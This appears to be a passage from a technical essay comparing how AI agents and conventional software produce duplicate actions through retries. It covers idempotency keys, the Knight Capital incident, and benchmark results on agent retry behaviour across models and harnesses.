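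The Hive bug resembles an agent's misreading of an error, because the program treated "cancelled" as "failed". The Spark bug resembles a late commit, because the first copy was still working after Spark had abandoned it. Both copies used the same identifier, which corrupted the record. In a payment system, a shared identifier would have been the remedy, because the service needs to recognise the two attempts as one operation. A system that must also tell the attempts apart, as Spark had to, needs a second identifier.

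The study has no category for duplicate effects. The bugs it examined usually caused stuck jobs, overloaded servers and damaged data. This doesn't show that duplicates are rare in conventional software, because the study didn't cover shops or payment companies. Its search for words such as "retry" and "resubmit" might also miss a report titled "customer charged twice".

Written retry rules can be inconsistent. Stoica and colleagues found that the database HBase retried one error in most of its retry loops but not all. HBase also failed for over a year to handle a temporary error that a library update had introduced.

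Ordinary testing rarely exposes such bugs, because temporary errors hardly ever occur during a test. At most 0.5% of the programs' tests dealt with retries. The team found 109 previously unknown bugs by forcing errors at the right places and having a language model read the code. *Push-Button Reliability Testing for Cloud-Backed Applications with Rainmaker* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2023) also reports using injected errors, which exposed 73 bugs in 11 applications that rely on cloud services.

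Repeated requests were a problem long before AI agents. In *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) point out that a network can remove the extra copies it makes itself, but not the ones an application makes. If an application sends a request again, the two requests "look like different messages" to the network. For example, a person who gets no response from a remote computer may log in a second time, or a program may mistake a delayed acknowledgement for a crash at the other end and repeat its request. They argue that only the application can recognise these repeats, because only the application has the information needed to do so.

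In a conventional payment program, the developer writes code that identifies repeated requests, for example by making the idempotency key from the order number. In an agent, the model processes the user's instructions, but the harness sends the requests. If the harness receives two differently worded receipts for Dana, it has no way to determine from the text alone whether the user wanted both sent. "End-to-End Arguments in System Design" (1984) describes much the same problem in networks, which can't detect duplicates created by the application because they look like different messages.

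Changed keys cause duplicates in conventional software too. *Why duplicate transactions happen*, a help page from the payment company Checkout.com, warns about shop software that generates a new key for every request. It also lists customers who click "pay" several times and software that retries while the first request is still in progress. Some reported duplicates are false alarms. A bank statement may show the hold on a customer's money and the payment itself as separate entries, which look like two charges. An investigator who suspects an agent should rule this out first.

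### Keys that expire before the retry arrives

A program can reuse the right idempotency key and still charge a customer twice if the provider has already deleted the key. *The Defect Is in the Arithmetic Between the Files* (Sharma, 2026) studies this fault in programs that read orders from a stream and charge for each one. After a crash, such a program returns to its last checkpoint and reprocesses every order since then. The repeated charge requests do no harm as long as the provider still has the keys.

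Sharma calculates the greatest age that an order can reach before the program processes it a second time:

H = c + p + d + r + δ(d + r) + L

- c is the time between checkpoints, and p is the minimum pause between them.
- d is the longest time the program is likely to stay down, and r is the delay before it restarts.
- δ(d + r) is the time the program needs to work through the orders that piled up. Sharma sets δ to 1, which means that clearing the backlog takes as long as the outage did.
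- L is the longest delay with which an order can arrive.

If the provider keeps keys for less than H, a customer may pay twice. In Sharma's example, the program saves a checkpoint every minute, could be down for 45 minutes and takes half a minute to restart. H is then 1 + 45 + 0.5 + 45.5 = 92 minutes, plus less than a minute for the other two terms. A key that lasts 24 hours is easily long enough, and could expire too soon only if the program were down for about 12 hours or more.

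The fault isn't visible in any single file, because the time between checkpoints is in a settings file, the expected outage may be in a guide for on-call staff, and the key's lifetime is in the provider's documentation. Sharma built a checker that combines these facts and ran it on 630 artificial programs, most of which contained a deliberate defect. It reported 515 problems and turned 335 of them into executable scenarios. The customer paid twice in 245 of those, while in the other 90 the provider recognised the repeated call as a duplicate.

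Sharma also ran 16 scenarios with real streaming software and a simulated payment provider. In six, keys expired too early and a second charge went through, but none of these produced a second charge when the provider kept the keys long enough. Another six had a missing key, a new key for each attempt or no protection against repeats, and these produced two charges however long the provider kept its keys.

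An earlier version of this experiment produced false results. To save time, Sharma scaled the key lifetimes down to 1.2 seconds, but restarting the program took about six seconds, so every key expired during the restart. The corrected version used 30-second lifetimes and measured the actual gap between attempts. The results are convincing evidence of the mechanism, but the experiment didn't measure how many real payment systems have the fault.

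Testing can easily miss these timing defects. A tester who simulated outages of up to five minutes would have found only 15% of them, no matter how many tests they ran. Finding all of them required simulating outages of up to 12 hours.

Agents can run into the same limit, especially if they wait for people. Suppose an agent charges a card on Friday afternoon and crashes before saving the result, and someone restarts it on Monday. If the provider deletes keys after 24 hours, reusing the original key won't prevent a second charge. Checking the customer's charges before retrying would work well, because a charge from Friday should be visible by Monday. Such a check is least reliable just after a timeout, but the key can still prevent a duplicate then.

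### Four million trades for 212 orders

On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital kept trading shares for orders it had already filled. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the error to software that did not count the shares already traded for each order.

Knight's software split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. An old part of the program counted the shares traded and stopped once the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using that part in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, it moved the counting step elsewhere in the program and didn't test the old part again. In July 2012, it installed new code that used the same activation flag as the old part, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. When customers' orders activated the old code on that server,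 it couldn't stop when an order was complete because it no longer had the count.

The server handled 212 customer orders and made 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or nearly 19,000 trades per order. Knight lost more than $460 million. It later agreed to pay $12 million to settle the SEC's charges, without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013).

The Knight case shows that software can repeat completed work without a language model, an error message or a retry. It is closer to the agent that emailed three invoices twice after compaction than to a lost reply, because in both cases evidence of the finished work still existed. Another part of Knight's system had detected that the orders were complete, but that information never reached the server. Likewise, the invoice agent's emails were in its Sent folder but missing from its context.

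Knight's old code had no working count, so it failed on every order it handled, whereas a summary may keep the record of an invoice one time and drop it the next. An agent that takes a few seconds over each call would do less damage before someone stopped it than a server making about 1,500 trades a second.

Knight could have limited its losses without understanding the bug. The SEC criticises Knight for having no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. An account that collected unexplained trades had a limit of $2 million, but exceeding the limit didn't block further orders. Before the market opened, 97 automated emails had mentioned the old code, and nobody acted on them.

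A harness could make a similar comparison, but it would have to count the emails sent for each invoice. A limit of one email per invoice would have blocked all three duplicates, while a total limit of 30 emails for 30 invoices would have let them through and then blocked the last three customers' invoices.

### The retry bugs that agents inherit

An agent's requests pass through the same libraries and hosting services as any other program's. Many companies run code on serverless platforms, which start a program only when someone needs it. *Automated Verification of Idempotence for Stateful Serverless Applications*, by Ding, Wang and colleagues, explains that these platforms rerun a failed program by default, so the program has to tolerate being repeated. An agent that runs on such a platform faces the same risk of repeating an action, however carefully its model interprets errors.

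Li's test of a careless retry layer, described in the first section, shows how much damage inherited code can do. Li also tested a layer that retried only after two errors, "too many requests" and "temporarily unavailable". In LIMBO, these errors always mean that the action didn't run. The table shows exactly-once success in episodes with a fault.

| Model | No retry layer | Retries timeouts and server errors too | Retries only the two safe errors |
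|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 79% | 51% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77% | 51% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 74% | 51% | 74% |
| MAI-Code 1.1 Flash | 59% | 48% | 59% |
| All four | 72% | 50% | Not reported |

The careless layer removed most of the advantage of a better model. GPT-6 Sol led MAI-Code 1.1 Flash by 20 percentage points without the layer, but by only 3 with it. A company that pays for a stronger model could therefore lose most of the benefit because of one default setting in a library.

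The layer also made the agents look more efficient. They completed just as many tasks, while the average number of tool calls fell from 8.7 to 6.6 and simulated time fell from 1.7 to 0.7 minutes per episode. The agents also no longer needed the operator. Someone who monitored only speed, cost and completed tasks would probably leave the layer on.

The choice of harness mattered far less. Li ran GPT-5.6 Sol in a plain loop and in three commercial harnesses, GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes and Codex CLI. In all four setups, duplicates appeared in 35% to 37% of episodes when an action ran despite an error or the transport delivered it twice, and in 0% when every write accepted a key. Li had predicted that the harness would account for at least 10% of the variation in duplicates that the study could explain. It accounted for 3% where a check could settle the outcome and none where a check couldn't.

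A harness could still cause duplicates. Li gave the harnesses the same instructions, started each episode fresh and tried to limit them to LIMBO's tools. The tasks were also fairly short, so they didn't test compaction or resuming after a crash, where harnesses may differ much more.

### The case that nothing is new

It is hard to dispute that, after a timeout, an agent faces the same uncertainty as any other client. Saltzer and colleagues described this uncertainty in 1984, and Li's proof about late requests applies to any client that has to act on what it can observe. But an agent can also become uncertain about an action that the service clearly confirmed, because the harness later removed the confirmation from the context. Knight's software had a comparable gap, but that came from a programming mistake, whereas a harness shortens the context as part of its normal operation.

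Each cause has at least a rough counterpart in conventional software. Hive misinterpreted an error, Spark stopped waiting for work that was still running, shops generate a new key for each attempt, Knight's server lacked a count, and payment programs repeat orders after a crash. The match is weakest for the changed request. Software that creates a new key for each attempt does so every time, and a developer can find the line of code responsible, whereas a model may reuse the key in most cases and change it in a few. A model may also rewrite a receipt because the first attempt timed out, which a conventional program doesn't do.

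Idempotency keys still work for agents, as LIMBO showed, but models sometimes omit or change them, so the harness has to keep the key and recognise which calls are retries of the same action. This is easier in conventional code because the retry is usually in the same few lines as the original request.

If those claims hold, the service should provide the protection and treat an agent like any other unreliable client. Li's results support much of this, but a company that uses agents often can't change the services they call. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, lets a service declare that a tool is safe to repeat, but Li notes that the declaration is only advisory. Li proposes that such standards include a key for every write that isn't idempotent, a way to check every write, and published limits on delays. Until services offer these, the harness has to do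 more to prevent duplicates. Even with these features, a service can't determine whether a customer wants to order the same item twice.

### The case that agents are a different kind of client

The first opposing argument is that agents decide to retry differently from conventional programs. A conventional program follows a rule that a developer wrote, while a model decides based on everything in its context. Earlier sections showed that one sentence in the instructions, a note about delays or the name of a key could change how often agents repeated an action or which key they used. A conventional retry loop reads none of these. Still, agents can behave consistently without a written rule, and HBase's retry loops show that developers' rules can be inconsistent.

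When an agent retries a request, the model can change the wording, the idempotency key or even the tool, so a service may not recognise the second request as a repeat. A harness can prevent much of this variation by resending the saved call, but not when the agent has to correct a faulty program that has already charged some of the customers.

A company that switches to a cheaper model can also change its retry behaviour without editing its own code. In LIMBO, some models hardly ever made a duplicate that a check could have prevented, while GPT-4.1 usually did, with the same tools and instructions. A library update can change retry behaviour too, as it did in HBase, where an error went unhandled for a year. But a developer can usually read what changed in a library, whereas the only practical way to learn how a new model handles a timeout is to test it.

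Some of the differences favour agents. An agent can ask a colleague whether a payment went through, or check with a search tool that no developer connected to the retry code. A conventional retry loop can't do either. If a service renames a field, an agent can read the error and correct its request, but a conventional program may fail until a developer fixes it.

In these respects, an agent resembles a person using a website. People also reword messages, lose track of what they have ordered and try again after an error, as the puzzled user did in 1984. This weakens the claim that services have never had to deal with such a client. It also suggests that defences built for people, such as a list of recent orders or a warning about an identical purchase, would be useful to agents. Unlike a filter that silently drops the order, a warning lets the agent explain that the user does want a second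 box.

### Where the differences matter

| Question | Conventional retry code | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the retry? | Usually an error or timeout that the code treats as temporary | Anything that makes the action look unfinished, such as an error, a missing record or a user's remark |
| What limits it? | A maximum number of attempts or a time limit, if the developer included one | The model's judgement and any limits in the harness |
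| Does the request stay the same? | Usually, though a faulty program may create a new key | Not necessarily, unless the harness resends the saved call |
| Where is the record of finished work? | In a database, queue or checkpoint | In the context, and in whatever the harness saves outside it |
| Can a tester reproduce the fault? | Usually, by causing the same error at the same point, though some faults depend on timing | Often, with the same fault and the same model, though the steps may vary |
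| What repairs it? | A change to the code or settings, or a key that the service honours | A key managed by the harness, a record outside the context, or a more careful model |

The limits in the second row can fail in both columns. Thirteen of the bugs that Stoica and colleagues studied involved a missing or faulty cap on retries. LIMBO's limit of 40 tool calls keeps an agent from running forever but still allows a second charge. A limit on charges per invoice would be more useful than a cap on retries or tool calls.

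### What the figures can settle

Li's estimates from the earlier sections partly support each side. The choice of model mattered most where an immediate check could show what had happened (53% of the variation the study's factors could explain), and the tool contract mattered most for late requests and repeated deliveries (81%).

These percentages depend on which models Li tested. In the experiment with commercial harnesses, which used only strong models, the model's share fell from 53% to 39%, slightly below the contract's share of 42%. Li also decided to separate the two groups of faults after planning the main analysis, so another study should confirm the split. The general pattern is still believable because it matches the duplicate rates for individual faults.

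The 53% also doesn't prove that models are a new kind of client. A study of ten conventional programs, only some of which checked before retrying, would probably find that the choice of program mattered a great deal.

Repeated runs provide better evidence about whether agents fail at random. Li ran 868 episodes twice under identical conditions, and both runs had the same outcome (duplicate or no duplicate) in all but about 35 episodes, or 96% of the total. Chance alone would have produced agreement in about 60%, judging by Li's statistic for agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa, 0.90). These results give little support to the idea that an agent will charge twice on one run and behave perfectly on the next.

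The 96% overstates how predictable the models themselves are. If a service delivers a request twice and accepts no key, a duplicate will occur whatever the model does, so some of the agreement comes from the service. The agents' first action after a timeout matched in only 82% of repeated runs, so they sometimes took different routes to the same result. This helps explain why Wu and colleagues found consequential differences in most of the runs they replayed from a checkpoint. They looked for any operation whose changed result could affect the task, while Li compared only whether a duplicate occurred.

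Regular failures are easier for a developer to find in testing but can do more harm in use. A test that injects a lost reply has a good chance of exposing a model that retries carelessly, and a few repetitions will catch most of the remaining variation. In use, though, if a company runs a thousand agents on one model and a service returns the same misleading error to all of them, many may make the same mistake at once. Having a second copy of the model approve each retry may not help much, because it could misread the error in the same way.

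A model can also be safer than a fixed retry loop. LIMBO's careless retry layer turned every lost acknowledgement into a duplicate, while the frontier models on their own almost never did. But a careless loop is easy to beat, since well-written conventional code checks first or reuses a key. The strong models behave like that well-written code in this situation, while GPT-4.1 behaves much more like the careless loop.
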